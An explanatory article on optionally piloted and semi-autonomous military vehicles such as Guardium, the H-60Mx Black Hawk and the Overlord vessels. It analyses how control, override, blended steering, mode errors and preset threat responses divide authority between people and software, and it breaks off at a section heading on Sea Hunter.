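# Optionally piloted and semi-autonomous vehicles: how onboard control, remote control, preset responses and human override divide authority

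## What these vehicles are and who can control them

An optionally piloted vehicle is an aircraft, boat or ground vehicle that can operate with or without a crew on board. Many are ordinary crewed vehicles to which engineers have added sensors, computers and a radio link so that they can also run without a crew. Pearl and Adams (2026), in *Optionally piloted aircraft*, argue that such aircraft suit missions where the danger varies a lot, because the operator gets the payload and range of a full-sized aircraft and can fly it without a crew when the danger is high. Between 2011 and 2014, the US Marine Corps used an optionally piloted helicopter, the Kaman K-MAX, to deliver more than 4.5 million pounds of cargo to bases in Afghanistan with nobody in the cockpit. As of September 2026, it was still the only optionally piloted aircraft to have flown operational missions in combat. The US Naval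 Postgraduate School converted a Cessna to stand in for a Predator drone in tests and training, without the cost and regulatory trouble of flying a real one.

The word "optionally" means only that nobody has to be in the seat. Other terms describe who or what controls the vehicle when the seat is empty. Remote operation means a person outside the vehicle operates some or all of its functions. A semi-autonomous vehicle performs some functions without human input while a person performs or supervises the rest. An autonomous vehicle performs every function its task requires without human input, though people still choose the task and set its limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2025), a briefing for US lawmakers, lists all three as ways of operating the Navy's unmanned craft.

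Who may be aboard a vehicle and who makes its decisions are separate questions. A helicopter with two pilots aboard may be flying on software alone, while a soldier several miles away may be controlling every turn of an empty jeep with a steering wheel. Pearl and Adams group remote and autonomous flight into a single "uncrewed" mode, which is sensible if the concern is who might be killed but doesn't show whether a remote pilot or software is flying.

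A vehicle's mode of control is who or what performs each function at a given moment. The mode can change during a trip. It can also be mixed, as when software holds the speed while a person picks the route. Published scales of autonomy capture such mixtures with varying success.

### On land: Guardium

Guardium was a small unmanned vehicle that the Israeli army used to patrol the Gaza border fence. G-Nius, a joint venture of Israel Aerospace Industries and Elbit Systems, built it on the chassis of the TomCar, an off-road buggy. According to Defense Update's *Guardium Autonomous Unmanned Ground Vehicle (UGV)*, the army chose it after an evaluation in 2005 and had its first batch by May 2008.

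Army Recognition's technical data sheet, *Guardium UGV*, describes a vehicle that could drive programmed patrols along border routes and react autonomously to unscheduled events, following guidelines that programmers had written for the site and its security doctrine. Such a reaction is a preset response, an action fixed in advance that the vehicle takes when its sensors report a specified condition. The data sheet gives a speed of 50 km/h in semi-autonomous mode, while Defense Update gives up to 80 km/h for autonomous driving, so neither figure is very reliable.

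In the Israeli military's own accounts from 2012, operating the vehicle sounds more like a driving job. DefenceTalk's *Israel Details IDF Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2012) describes soldiers in a control room with joysticks, pedals, a steering wheel and live video. They needed a driving licence and a four-month course, and they worked six-hour shifts. The vehicle was then unarmed and carried cameras and a loudspeaker. When a suspicious person approached the fence, the soldiers switched on the loudspeaker, ordered the person to freeze and called in ground forces. When the camera picked up a footprint on the dirt path, they alerted the army's trackers. Another military account, DefenceTalk's *Israel Touts Unmanned Ground Vehicle Operations* (2012), says the vehicle could drive itself and respond to obstacles and events while a war room operated it. But in the incidents described, the responses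 came from soldiers watching a screen, so it is unclear how much the vehicle reacted under its preset guidelines in practice.

Nobody rode in Guardium on patrol. It was remotely operated and semi-autonomous without being optionally piloted.

The Guardium did not lead to the market its makers hoped for. In 2015 the army planned to replace it with Border Patroller, a larger vehicle based on a Ford pickup and able to carry a remotely controlled weapon, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF expects UGVs robots to play ever greater roles in combat*. The Guardium's maker, G-Nius, closed in 2016. It had received more than 250 million shekels (about $66 million) of government research money and found no foreign buyers, according to Defense News' *G-Nius Folds From Low Interest in Unmanned Ground Systems*. The vehicles on the border were prototypes in a pilot programme, which Elbit promised to keep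 supporting. It is unclear whether any original Guardium still runs. By April 2021 the army was introducing a different robot on the same border, the Jaguar, which carries a machine gun and can drive itself around obstacles to a set destination. IDF's *‘Jaguar’* (2021) says observers and commanders keep "full operational control" while it does so.

### In the air: the H-60Mx Black Hawk

In March 2026 the US Army took delivery of the H-60Mx, a Black Hawk transport helicopter that its engineers and the manufacturer, Sikorsky, had rebuilt to fly with or without a pilot. The two main changes, according to the Army's release on DVIDS (2026), the US military's media service, were to the controls and the software. Electronic "fly-by-wire" controls replaced the mechanical ones, so that computers can work the flight controls. Sikorsky's autonomy software, MATRIX, runs on top of this system and can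 manage a flight from takeoff to landing. It came out of a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to build a removable automation kit for existing aircraft.

Pilots on board can fly the resulting helicopter, a crew on the ground can direct it, or its own software can complete a mission. The Army's release describes the ground crew as "supervising remotely", while AVweb's *Army Receives First Optionally Piloted Black Hawk* describes the helicopter as "controlled remotely from a ground station". These phrases describe different jobs. Supervisory control means watching an automated function and stepping in when needed, without steering continuously. A person doing this may be much slower to notice trouble than someone flying the helicopter by hand.

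Other Black Hawks had already shown that the technology worked. In February 2022, one flew for 30 minutes with nobody aboard. Military Times reports that in a 2025 exercise, a National Guard soldier used a touchscreen tablet to have another carry a 2,900-pound water trailer slung underneath. The soldier was not a pilot, which suggests that little of the flying had to be done by hand.

The H-60Mx is still a test aircraft. According to Taylor (2026), in *Autonomy suite integrated on UH-60MX Black Hawk helicopter for U.S. Army*, the Army owns and operates it, and the Army's Combat Capabilities Development Command will test its autonomy functions and develop procedures for using them. Defense Daily's *Army’s Work With H-60Mx Black Hawk To Inform Bringing Autonomy To MV-75* reports that officials in April described it as a testbed for the MV-75, the tiltrotor aircraft the Army plans to field from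 2030. In September, Pearl and Adams wrote that its main trials were still to come.

Reports in November 2026 described an optionally piloted Black Hawk avoiding obstacles over Tennessee. *Autonomous Black Hawk Demonstrates Obstacle Avoidance* (Ryan, 2026) identifies it as the RUC-60, a different aircraft from the H-60Mx. The RUC-60 is an older UH-60L that the company Near Earth Autonomy converted using its own flight software. The developers want it to carry up to 8,000 pounds of cargo with no crew and no continuous contact with the ground. On 19 November it took off and landed by itself, followed the terrain at 300 feet and checked rough landing areas for slopes and other hazards. Operators sent it holding commands from more than 45 nautical miles away. The flights are good evidence that a converted Black Hawk can do these things, but they don't show how well the H-60Mx does them.

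### At sea: the Overlord vessels

The Overlord vessels are four US Navy prototypes, named Nomad, Ranger, Mariner and Vanguard, each about 194 feet long. They have carried around six sailors, although the Navy calls them unmanned. The sailors can perform by hand most of the functions that the ship normally automates. The Congressional Research Service said that "optionally or lightly manned" might be a more accurate description of the larger ships meant to follow them, at least in the early years.

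They also show how quickly the mode of control can change. During a 2022 exercise in Hawaii, Nomad and Ranger left Pearl Harbor under the control of an operations centre in San Diego, according to Defense One's *Robot Ships Debut at RIMPAC* (2022). The following year Ranger and Mariner crossed the Pacific with two smaller vessels, visiting Japan and Australia. The four covered a combined 46,651 nautical miles, mostly under autonomous navigation, according to DVIDS's *Integrated Battle Problem 23.2 concludes*. Potomac Officers Club's *US Navy Fields Four Unmanned Surface Vehicles* reported that operators kept them fully autonomous except around docking. Safety personnel aboard still disabled the Overlord vessels 13 times during that exercise, the programme's manager said in Defense Daily's *Navy Unmanned Official Optimistic On USV Testing and Improvements To Fix Autonomy*.

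The Navy sold Nomad in 2024, and it returned to commercial service. The U.S. Navy's official fact file, *Overlord Unmanned Surface Vessels (OUSV)* (2025), placed Ranger and Mariner at Port Hueneme in California and listed Vanguard as still under construction in August 2025. *Commander of Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 12 concludes early command tour* (Davidson, 2026) names Ranger among the vessels that a Navy division had been operating up to February 2026.

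*Navy Shifts Toward Fully Unmanned Surface Fleet* (Smith, 2025) reported that by August 2025 Navy officials had moved away from optional crews and preferred designs that keep sailors off the ship altogether. The War Zone's *Crew Optional Designs Could Be Barred By Law* reported that a draft defence bill that December would have the Navy consider only designs built from the start to sail without a crew for the first batch of its next drone ships. Leaving out what a crew needs makes a ship cheaper and easier to build in numbers, but it also leaves nobody aboard to do what the safety personnel did 13 times in 2023.

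The Navy then closed that programme in March 2026 and opened a broader one for medium-sized vessels, according to Military Times' *US Navy launches new Golden Fleet-era USV program, terminates old one* (2026). By the autumn it had arranged to buy 30 vessels from three firms, at an average of $40 million each. The sea trials before the purchase included a test of whether each vessel could navigate autonomously under the international collision rules, according to ExecutiveGov's *Navy Awards $1.2B in MUSV Production Agreements to 3 Firms*.

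### An invented patrol vehicle

The following example is a simple, invented vehicle, which is easier to reason about than real ones with their secret specifications and complicated histories.

The vehicle patrols a border fence at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), somewhat slower than the data-sheet speed for Guardium. Software keeps it on its route. When its sensors detect a person near the fence, it sends an alert and a camera picture to a control room, switches on its lamps and plays a recorded warning. An officer approved these responses before the patrol began. The vehicle has a driver's seat with a wheel and pedals, and the control room has a matching set, so a person in either place can take over driving. The vehicle carries no weapon at first.

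The vehicle is optionally piloted because it has a driver's seat, even when the seat is empty. On an ordinary night it is semi-autonomous, with software driving and an operator watching from the control room. If the operator takes over the driving, the vehicle is remotely operated. If a soldier on board takes over, it is for the moment much like any other car. The example uses a speed of ten metres per second, so the vehicle passes another ten metres of fence for every second before someone acts.

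### What "in control" can mean

The question "Who was in control of this vehicle at two in the morning?" could mean at least four things.

They might mean practical control, the ability to make the vehicle do something at that moment. Anyone who can reach a working steering wheel has it, including a mechanic who is aboard only to listen to the gearbox. Software has practical control of the steering while it is steering. This control can pass from software to a person at the press of a button, without anything else having to change.

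Operational authority is the recognised power to decide what the vehicle does. The mechanic could grab the wheel but is authorised to do so only if orders or an emergency allow it. The shift commander may never touch the controls but has the authority to end the patrol. If the radio link fails, the commander keeps that authority but cannot use it. Authority can also sit several levels of command above whoever operates the controls. Defense One reported that, at the 2022 exercise in Hawaii, an American destroyer controlled a smaller unmanned vessel called Seahawk and reported to a Singaporean commander, who worked under a South Korean admiral.

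Operational responsibility is the duty to ensure that the vehicle is operated safely and lawfully. It often goes with authority, but several people can hold parts of it at once. The officer who approved the warning rules should have checked that they suit this stretch of fence, and the operator should be watching the screen. On the Overlord vessels, for example, one office owns the prototypes, while contractors and two Navy units operate them, according to the U.S. Navy fact file. With so many parties involved, someone has to decide beforehand who has which duty.

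Legal liability means being answerable in law, through punishment or compensation, for harm that has occurred. An operator who sleeps through a quiet shift has failed in a duty, but there is no injury to answer for. If the vehicle hits and injures a farm worker during that shift, the operator and others may be liable, depending on the law that applies. They could include the company that made a faulty sensor, even though it had no authority over the patrol and did not operate the vehicle.

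## Dividing control function by function

The patrol vehicle at the border fence is semi-autonomous on an ordinary night, and so is a family car with its cruise control on, but the label isn't much help to the person in charge of either. A new operator who knew only that the patrol vehicle was semi-autonomous couldn't tell whether to watch the road, watch the fence or wait for a prompt from the software.

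"Unmanned" can mislead in the same way. Schroer (2016), who had flown the Predator for the Air National Guard, wrote in *Autonomous Warplanes* that the Predator and the Reaper had essentially no autonomous capability beyond a limited ability to fly home along a programmed route after losing contact with the ground. A pilot flew these drones, the best-known in the American military, over a satellite link, and they had less automation than most aircraft with a pilot in the cockpit.

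A single weapon can perform some functions by itself and leave others to a person. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, split a weapon into four functions: mobility, navigation, targeting and triggering. Precision-guided munitions move and trigger by themselves, and some also navigate, but a person picks the target. The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun finds targets by itself with motion detectors but depends on a person to trigger it. Ranking the two by autonomy would require deciding which function counts most.

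### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known attempt to grade the division of work between people and computers came from research on undersea robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied vehicles that people operated from a distance, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. They listed ten ways to divide a task, which in paraphrase are:

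1. The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person may ignore.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person decides whether to do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it.
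7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked.
9. The computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the person.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for a vehicle with a distant operator, because it changes what the vehicle does when the operator doesn't respond. Suppose the patrol vehicle's software proposes leaving the track to inspect a gap in the fence. If the operator is asleep, a level 5 vehicle stays on the track, while a level 6 vehicle leaves it. The levels above 6 differ mostly in what the person finds out afterwards.

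The ten levels apply to a task as a whole, but noticing a person by the fence and deciding how to respond are different kinds of work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore grades four stages separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can range from no automation to full automation.

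Two versions of the patrol vehicle show the difference this makes. In the first, software sweeps the cameras and picks out human shapes, and an operator decides whether to issue a warning and reads it over the loudspeaker. In the second, the operator searches the video for people and presses a single key, after which software drives the vehicle closer, turns on the lamps and plays a recording. Both are semi-autonomous, but they fail differently. If the software in the first version misses somebody, the operator may never know there was a decision to make. If the operator in the second looks away, the automation is useless because it starts only after the key press. The soldiers who ran Guardium in 2012 seem to have worked much more like the second operator, at least in finding people and footprints on a screen.

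Parasuraman and colleagues meant their scheme to help designers decide what to automate. They wanted designers to consider first how a given arrangement affects the people working with it, then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its mistakes would be. They argued that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, so an operator who no longer steers may still have a demanding job.

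### Objections to levels

Military agencies produced many autonomy scales of their own, which don't agree with one another. The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) compares several. The four-level scale for the X-45, an experimental combat drone, begins with "manual operation", in which a person directs every mission function but the aircraft still flies itself. The Army's ten-level scale for ground vehicles begins with a person sending steering commands. Level 1 could therefore describe both a drone steered by software and a truck steered by a person.

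The Army's scale also mixes how much a vehicle does alone with how hard its task is. Its middle levels deal with hazards and rough ground, and level 8 adds cooperation with other vehicles. The committee wanted separate measures for the number of different activities a system can carry out and its degree of autonomy in each. A thermostat, for example, is completely autonomous at a trivial task, while a crewed fighter has a complicated mission and little automation. When the committee plotted the drones of the day on these two axes, those with harder missions generally had more autonomy. The committee suspected that designers had linked the two without noticing.

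*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two meanings of "autonomy". Self-sufficiency is the ability to manage without help, and self-directedness is freedom from outside control. The early Mars rovers were more self-sufficient than self-directed, because NASA feared an expensive failure and had a large team of engineers control their every move. A patrol vehicle with poor sensors and nobody watching it would be more self-directed than self-sufficient. A scale that counts only the absence of supervision would rate that vehicle highly, although it would need supervision more than the rovers did.

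The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, calls the effort to define levels of autonomy "counter-productive" in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). According to the board, Sheridan's levels were a way to describe what a person and a computer were doing at a given moment in a mission. Planners had turned them into a development roadmap, as if a vehicle stayed at one level for a whole mission and each level were harder to build than the last. A real mission has many functions, some running at the same time, and the division of work in each can change along the way. In a briefing on its findings, the board recommended that the Pentagon abandon the effort to define levels.

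The board also argued that levels lead to bad designs because they focus engineers on the computer and leave gaps that extra staff then have to fill. This is plausible but harder to establish than the point about changing missions, since a rushed project can leave the same gaps even if nobody mentions levels.

The four-stage scheme avoids some of these criticisms, but it has a problem with evidence. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe what operators of complex systems actually do. They wanted researchers to spend less time on constrained, artificial tasks and more on the problems that designers of real systems face. Researchers would have to observe an operator who is assigned on a chart to supervise a function to find out whether the operator is actually supervising it.

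People still propose new levels of autonomy. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five for software agents and treats autonomy as a choice developers make separately from how capable the agent is. The naval committee had asked vehicle designers to think in much the same way. Levels are convenient and do little harm when they describe one function at one moment, but they cause problems when a single number has to cover a whole vehicle.

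### The patrol vehicle, function by function

A table is clumsier than a single number but far more useful. The table below describes the hypothetical patrol vehicle on an ordinary night, with an empty driver's seat, a working radio link and no weapon.

| Function | Who acts | Who supervises | Who can override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route-following | Software steers and holds the speed | Operator in the control room | Operator, by taking the wheel |
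| Obstacle avoidance | Software brakes for anything in the way | Operator, through the camera | Nobody during the braking; the operator can then drive around |
| Threat detection | Software flags a possible person | Operator checks the picture | Operator, by dismissing the alert or raising one the software missed |
| Threat response | Software lights the lamps and plays the warning | Operator | Operator, by switching them off |
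| Use of force | Soldiers whom the operator calls to the fence | Their commander | Their commander, by ordering them to stop |

The vehicle is semi-autonomous in the first four rows and has no role in the fifth. If the army mounted a gun on the roof, only the fifth row would need new entries. The vehicle could still be called "semi-autonomous" after that change, so the label is not a reliable guide to how control is divided.

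Override works in both directions, so software can also overrule the operator. If the operator drives straight at a concrete block, the software brakes and the operator cannot prevent this. Many ordinary cars do the same with automatic emergency braking. The designers decided that software should prevail over a person for this one function.

When the operator takes the wheel, they take over only the route-following. Software still flags people and plays warnings, and the operator is still supposed to supervise it. Someone who was watching four functions is now driving through a camera while watching the other three. A designer might add a second operator, or have the vehicle switch off its warnings whenever a person drives. Switching off the warnings creates a new danger if the driver doesn't know they are off.

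The table omits the officer who approved the warnings beforehand because its columns cover only the people and software at work during the patrol. The last column assumes a working radio link, and most of it would be empty without one.

### Switched and blended control

A vehicle that both a person and a computer can steer needs a way to combine their commands. Sheridan and Verplank distinguished trading control, when the person and computer work on the same task at different times, from sharing control, when they work on it at the same time. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, complain that even specialists misuse "shared control" for any arrangement in which imperfect automation needs a person. Most of those arrangements are traded control, with the person watching while the automation does the work.

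Trading is switched control: one agent commands at a time. When the operator takes the patrol vehicle's wheel, the software's steering commands stop counting.

In blended control, both sets of commands count at once. The simplest version is a weighted average:

u = a × h + (1 − a) × m

Here h is the human's command, m is the machine's, and u is the command that reaches the vehicle. The weight a lies between 0 and 1. The person has full control at a = 1, and the machine does at a = 0. Switched control is the special case in which a takes only those two values. Tabassum and Bai (2021), in *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control*, describe the weight as the degree of authority, which engineers can fix in advance or let vary.

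Suppose a concrete block one metre wide stands in the middle of the track, 20 metres ahead of the patrol vehicle. The vehicle is 1.5 metres wide, so its centre must pass at least 1.25 metres to one side of the block's centre. The operator steers 10 degrees to the left and the software steers 6 degrees to the right. For simplicity, this example treats these angles as the vehicle's directions of travel and ignores turning time and emergency braking. Either command alone would make the vehicle miss the block, since by the time it got there the operator's would have carried it about 3.5 metres to the left and the software's about 2.1 metres to the right.

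Now blend them equally, counting left as positive:

u = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2

The vehicle heads 2 degrees to the left, moves about 0.7 metres sideways and hits the block. Any value of *a* between about 0.15 and 0.6 produces a collision, not just equal weighting. Averaging works well when the two commands are nearly the same, but that is also when it makes the least difference.

If the vehicle's log records only that it steered 2 degrees to the left, an investigator cannot tell whose command produced the turn. The log would show the same figure if the operator and the software had both steered 2 degrees to the left, or if the operator had steered 20 degrees to the left with a weight of 0.1 while the software steered straight ahead. To distinguish these cases, the investigator would need the operator's command (h), the software's command (m) and the weight (a) for every moment before the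 impact.

Even the full record wouldn't give a simple answer about blame. The command that steered the vehicle into the block combined the operator's input with the software's, and the vehicle would have missed if either had steered alone. The weight doesn't measure the operator's share of the blame either. With a = 0.9, the operator seems to be almost entirely in control, but if the operator steers 4 degrees left and the software issues a faulty command of 36 degrees right, the two cancel out (0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 36 = 0). The investigator would also want to know who chose the weight and whether the operator knew its value.

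Some forms of blending are easier on the operator. In haptic shared control, the software pushes on the same steering wheel the driver is holding. The driver can feel the push and resist it, and the angle of the steering wheel still sets the angle of the road wheels. An operator turning left to avoid the block would feel the wheel pull to the right. With the weighted average, the operator would turn the wheel 10 degrees to the left but the vehicle would go almost straight, and the operator might have no sign of the conflict with the software until the block filled the screen.

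De Winter and colleagues disagree about whether haptic shared control or switched control is better for cars, and they wrote their article as a debate. One of them thinks sharing keeps drivers involved, so that they can catch the automation's mistakes. Another thinks switching is the better way to make roads safer. They settle on a compromise in which sharing works better in moderately complicated surroundings and switching works better in simple ones. They know of only a few studies that compare the two directly, so this is more a hypothesis than a finding. If it holds, switching would suit a vehicle driving on a quiet track along a fence.

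A vehicle can also use both at once. De Winter and colleagues give the example of a driver who shares the steering with software and hands the speed over to adaptive cruise control. Two people discussing "shared control" of that car could mean different functions, such as steering or speed.

### Who chooses the mode

A person or an automated system has to decide which control arrangement applies at any moment. *Cooperative Interface for a Swarm of UAVs* (Saget, Legras and Coppin, 2008) treats this as a second level of authority, above the authority to perform the task, and gives the example of a drone with three landing modes. The operator can land it by remote control, it can land automatically with no possibility of intervention, or it can land automatically while the operator can still disconnect the autopilot and take over. The operator's role differs in each mode, so choosing the mode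 also determines that role.

Researchers call this power invocation authority. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* describes giving it to the operator, to the computer, or to both, with each suggesting changes for the other to approve. A computer with this authority might respond to an emergency, a map location or signs that the driver is distracted.

An early US drone design put people firmly on top. *Vehicle Control and Autopilot Requirements*, a slide from a briefing on the design, describes three modes:

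- In Auto Flight, the aircraft follows a program that the crew loaded before launch. If all goes to plan, nobody sends it a single command.
- In Directed Flight, the operator sends instructions such as hold, land or return to base, or sets a heading, speed and altitude. These override Auto Flight.
- In Manual Flight, commands from a stick and throttle on the ground control the aircraft directly. These override both other modes.

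The operator's hold command overrides a programmed turn, and moving the stick overrides the hold. The operator can also send a new route during the flight without taking the aircraft out of Auto Flight mode.

"Manual" commands, however, don't necessarily come from a person. The design let an autopilot on the ground use the same channel, for instance to take over and land the aircraft, and its commands were identical to a pilot's. The ranking therefore put ground control above onboard control, which put people above software only while a person was at the controls on the ground.

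Under a strict ranking like this, the vehicle never rejects a command from a higher mode. Other designs allow it to. On the X-45 scale, an operator who is managing "by exception" can cancel an action only within a set time, after which the system carries on. Tabassum and Bai simulated a drone on course to meet another aircraft, with a radio link that can delay the exchange with its pilot by up to ten seconds. The drone's software uses a precomputed table to determine how long it can safely wait for the pilot in each situation. If the pilot's command arrives in time, the software searches for a safe manoeuvre of the kind the pilot chose. If it doesn't, the drone's own avoidance system takes over. Over 10,000 simulated encounters, this arrangement increased the use of pilots' commands by 15.81 per cent compared with the avoidance system alone, and it caused no near mid-air collisions. The other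 aircraft moved according to fixed probabilities, so a real pilot flying unpredictably would be a harder test.

The argument for letting a machine refuse to hand over control is that the person asking may have less information about the vehicle's situation than the software has. An operator who has just sat down, for example, may not have seen the block. But if the sensors have failed, a refusal shuts out the only person who can see the problem. For the patrol vehicle, a sensible compromise would be to let the software delay a request to drive but never a request to stop. A drone has no equally safe equivalent of stopping. In both cases, the refusal follows a rule that a designer wrote and somebody approved. As Bradshaw and colleagues point out, only people decide how much authority to delegate to a machine.

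### Mode confusion and competing control stations

People can know the rules for changing modes and still be wrong about which mode the device is in. De Winter and colleagues quote a definition that describes a mode error as an action that suits one mode when the device is in another. Such errors are more likely when a system has many modes and can switch modes by itself. Investigators have implicated them in aviation accidents and in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

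Suppose the patrol vehicle's software stopped braking for obstacles whenever a person took the wheel. An operator who had spent three hours watching it brake for stray dogs might take over and trust it to brake for the next one. To prevent this mistake, the operator would need a display that showed who or what was performing each function, much like the table above, rather than a single lamp marked "manual".

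Switching control stations can cause a mode error even when everyone agrees who should be flying. On 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone belonging to US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona. Its ground station had two similar consoles, and either could be used to fly the aircraft or operate its camera. The lever that controlled the engine's fuel on the flying console adjusted the camera on the other one. When the flying console locked up, the pilot switched control of the aircraft to the camera console.

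The procedure was to set the levers on the new console to match those on the old one before switching. According to SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*, the pilot was in a hurry and didn't do so. The lever on the new console was in a position that had been harmless while it controlled the camera, but when control switched, it cut off the fuel and the engine stopped. The US accident investigator, the NTSB, gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist, together with the absence of a flight instructor who should have been in the ground station. It also listed the repeated console lockups and the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance procedures as factors.

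Following the checklist would have saved the aircraft, and so would designing the new console to keep the existing fuel setting until the pilot moved the lever to match it. Simply blocking the switch between consoles would have been worse, because it could have left the pilot stuck at a frozen console with the engine still running.

The patrol vehicle has one steering wheel on board and another in the control room, so two people could try to drive it at once, whereas at Nogales only one pilot was trying to fly. Its designers could give control to whoever claimed it last, which allows a quick rescue but also lets two frightened people repeatedly take control from each other. They could require the current driver to release control first, which prevents this but fails if the driver has fainted. Or they could give the onboard wheel priority, since it needs no radio link. That would work well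 if a trained soldier were in the seat, but badly if the occupant were a mechanic who was there to listen to the gearbox.

Blending the inputs from the two steering wheels would be the worst choice, for the same reason that the vehicle hit the concrete block. Under any of the other rules, only one wheel controls the vehicle at a time, so each wheel needs a light that shows whether it is active. Without that light, the person at the inactive wheel may keep steering and believe the vehicle is responding, as long as it happens to go the right way.

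## Preset responses to detected threats

When the patrol vehicle detects someone at the fence, it normally turns on its lights and plays a warning without waiting for the operator's approval. An officer approved this response before the patrol began, when nobody knew who would appear. Whether it suits that person depends on what the sensors detect, how the software classifies it and which action the officer assigned to that class.

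### From sensor reading to report

A preset response has five steps. A sensor produces a reading, such as a warm patch on the thermal camera. Software classifies the reading, perhaps as a possible person. A rule matches that class to an action. The vehicle carries out the action, then logs what it detected and did and reports this to the operator.

Any of these steps can fail, and each failure needs a different fix. If the camera misses the warm patch, the vehicle needs a better camera. If the software labels goats as people, it needs a better classifier. If the vehicle correctly detects a farm worker but plays him a warning in a language he doesn't speak, the equipment has worked correctly and the officer needs to change the rule. The log needs an entry for each step, because an investigator who knew only that the lamps came on couldn't tell which step had failed.

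A vehicle with several responses also needs rules for moving between them. Engineers often write these as a state machine, which lists the conditions a device can be in and the events that move it from one to another. This one would do for the unarmed patrol vehicle:

| State | What the vehicle does | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol | Drives its route at 10 metres per second | Software detects a possible person near the fence: investigate |
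| Investigate | Stops, points its cameras at the contact, and sends the operator an alert and a picture | A second sensor confirms a person: warn. Ten seconds pass without confirmation: patrol |
| Warn | Lights its lamps and plays the recording | The person leaves: patrol. The person comes within 15 metres: withdraw. Thirty seconds pass: wait for operator |
| Withdraw | Backs 200 metres down the track it has just driven | It has gone 200 metres, or something blocks the track: wait for operator |
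| Wait for operator | Stands still, keeps filming and repeats the alert | The operator orders another state. After two minutes without an answer, it alerts the shift commander and goes on waiting |

The operator can order any of these states at any time, or take the wheel. Losing the radio link would need a separate response.

Suppose the thermal camera detects a man asleep against the fence. The vehicle stops and alerts the operator. Four seconds later, a second sensor confirms that he is a person, and the warning starts. He doesn't stir, so after another 30 seconds the vehicle stops the warning and waits for the operator. If the operator doesn't respond, the shift commander is alerted 2 minutes and 34 seconds after the first detection. The officer may have judged this delay acceptable, but more likely approved each time-out separately and never added them up.

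The time-outs also determine what happens when nobody answers. This vehicle stays with the sleeping man indefinitely, leaving the rest of the fence unwatched. It could return to its patrol after two minutes, but it would then stop watching the man.

Some faults show up only when the states run in sequence. A tarpaulin flapping on the fence could register as a person on one sensor but not the other. The vehicle would stop for ten seconds, return to patrol, detect the tarpaulin and stop again, and might never get past. The designers could make it ignore the same spot for five minutes after a failed confirmation, but anyone who noticed this could hang up a tarpaulin, wait for the vehicle to drive on and cut the fence behind it.

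### What a mistake costs

A preset response can report a threat, evade it, protect the vehicle or apply force. The software could trigger one of these responses in error, for example by mistaking a farm worker with a hoe for a man with a rifle.

Suppose a vehicle patrolling a fence mistakes a worker carrying a hoe for a threat. If it only reports the detection, the operator looks at the picture, sees the hoe and loses ten seconds. If it evades, it swerves off the track before anyone has looked at the picture. This usually wastes a little time, but the vehicle could go into a ditch if there is one beside the track. If it withdraws to protect itself, it leaves its stretch of fence unguarded, and people can learn to drive it away by walking towards it with a hoe. If it fires, it may kill the worker before the operator has seen the picture.

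The software has made the same mistake each time, but the harm depends on how hard the action is to undo and how much of it happens before a person can check. Missing a real rifleman is also dangerous, so the designers can't require near-certainty before every response.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the vehicle meets 1,000 contacts over a few months, most of them farm workers, goats and dogs, and 2 of them are threats. If the software detects 95 per cent of threats and raises an alarm for 2 per cent of harmless contacts, it would be expected to raise about 20 false alarms and about 2 real ones.

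Real alarms: 0.95 × 2 = 1.9

False alarms: 0.02 × 998 ≈ 20

Share of alarms that are real: 1.9 ÷ (1.9 + 20) ≈ 0.09

Only about 9 per cent of the roughly 22 alarms are real, because the false-alarm rate, though low, applies to 998 harmless contacts, and there are only two real threats to detect.

Even if the software caught every threat, only about 9 per cent of alarms would still be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.2 per cent would raise that share to about 49 per cent. A second look can help even more, which is the reason for the "investigate" state. If a second sensor with the same error rates had to agree before the alarm sounded, and the two sensors' errors were independent, about 82 per cent of alarms would be real, but the system would miss nearly 10 per cent of threats instead of 5. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, since a goat the size and temperature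 of a crouching man may well fool both sensors.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common threats are. If 100 of the 1,000 contacts were threats, 84 per cent of the alarms would be real with the same software. A rule that an officer approved during a wave of attacks could therefore be a bad rule a month later if attacks had become rarer, even if the rule itself had not changed.

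How likely a threat must be to justify a preset response depends on the losses from a false alarm and a missed threat. Let p be the probability that a contact is a threat, F the loss from responding to a harmless contact, and M the loss from failing to respond to a real threat. Assuming the response always works, it is justified when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p is greater than F ÷ (F + M). The table sets M at 100 and uses invented values for F.

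| Response | Cost of a needless response (F) | Chance of a threat needed |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 1 | 1% |
| Evade | 5 | 5% |
| Protect the vehicle | 20 | 17% |
| Apply force | 1,000 | 91% |

An alarm that is right 9 per cent of the time is reliable enough to justify sending a report or swerving, but not leaving the post or shooting. At that accuracy, shooting would make sense only if killing a harmless person, such as a farm worker, mattered less than a tenth as much as missing a threat. The conclusion about force therefore doesn't depend on giving the worker's life an exact value, which many people would object to doing at all.

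### Evading ships: Sea Hunter

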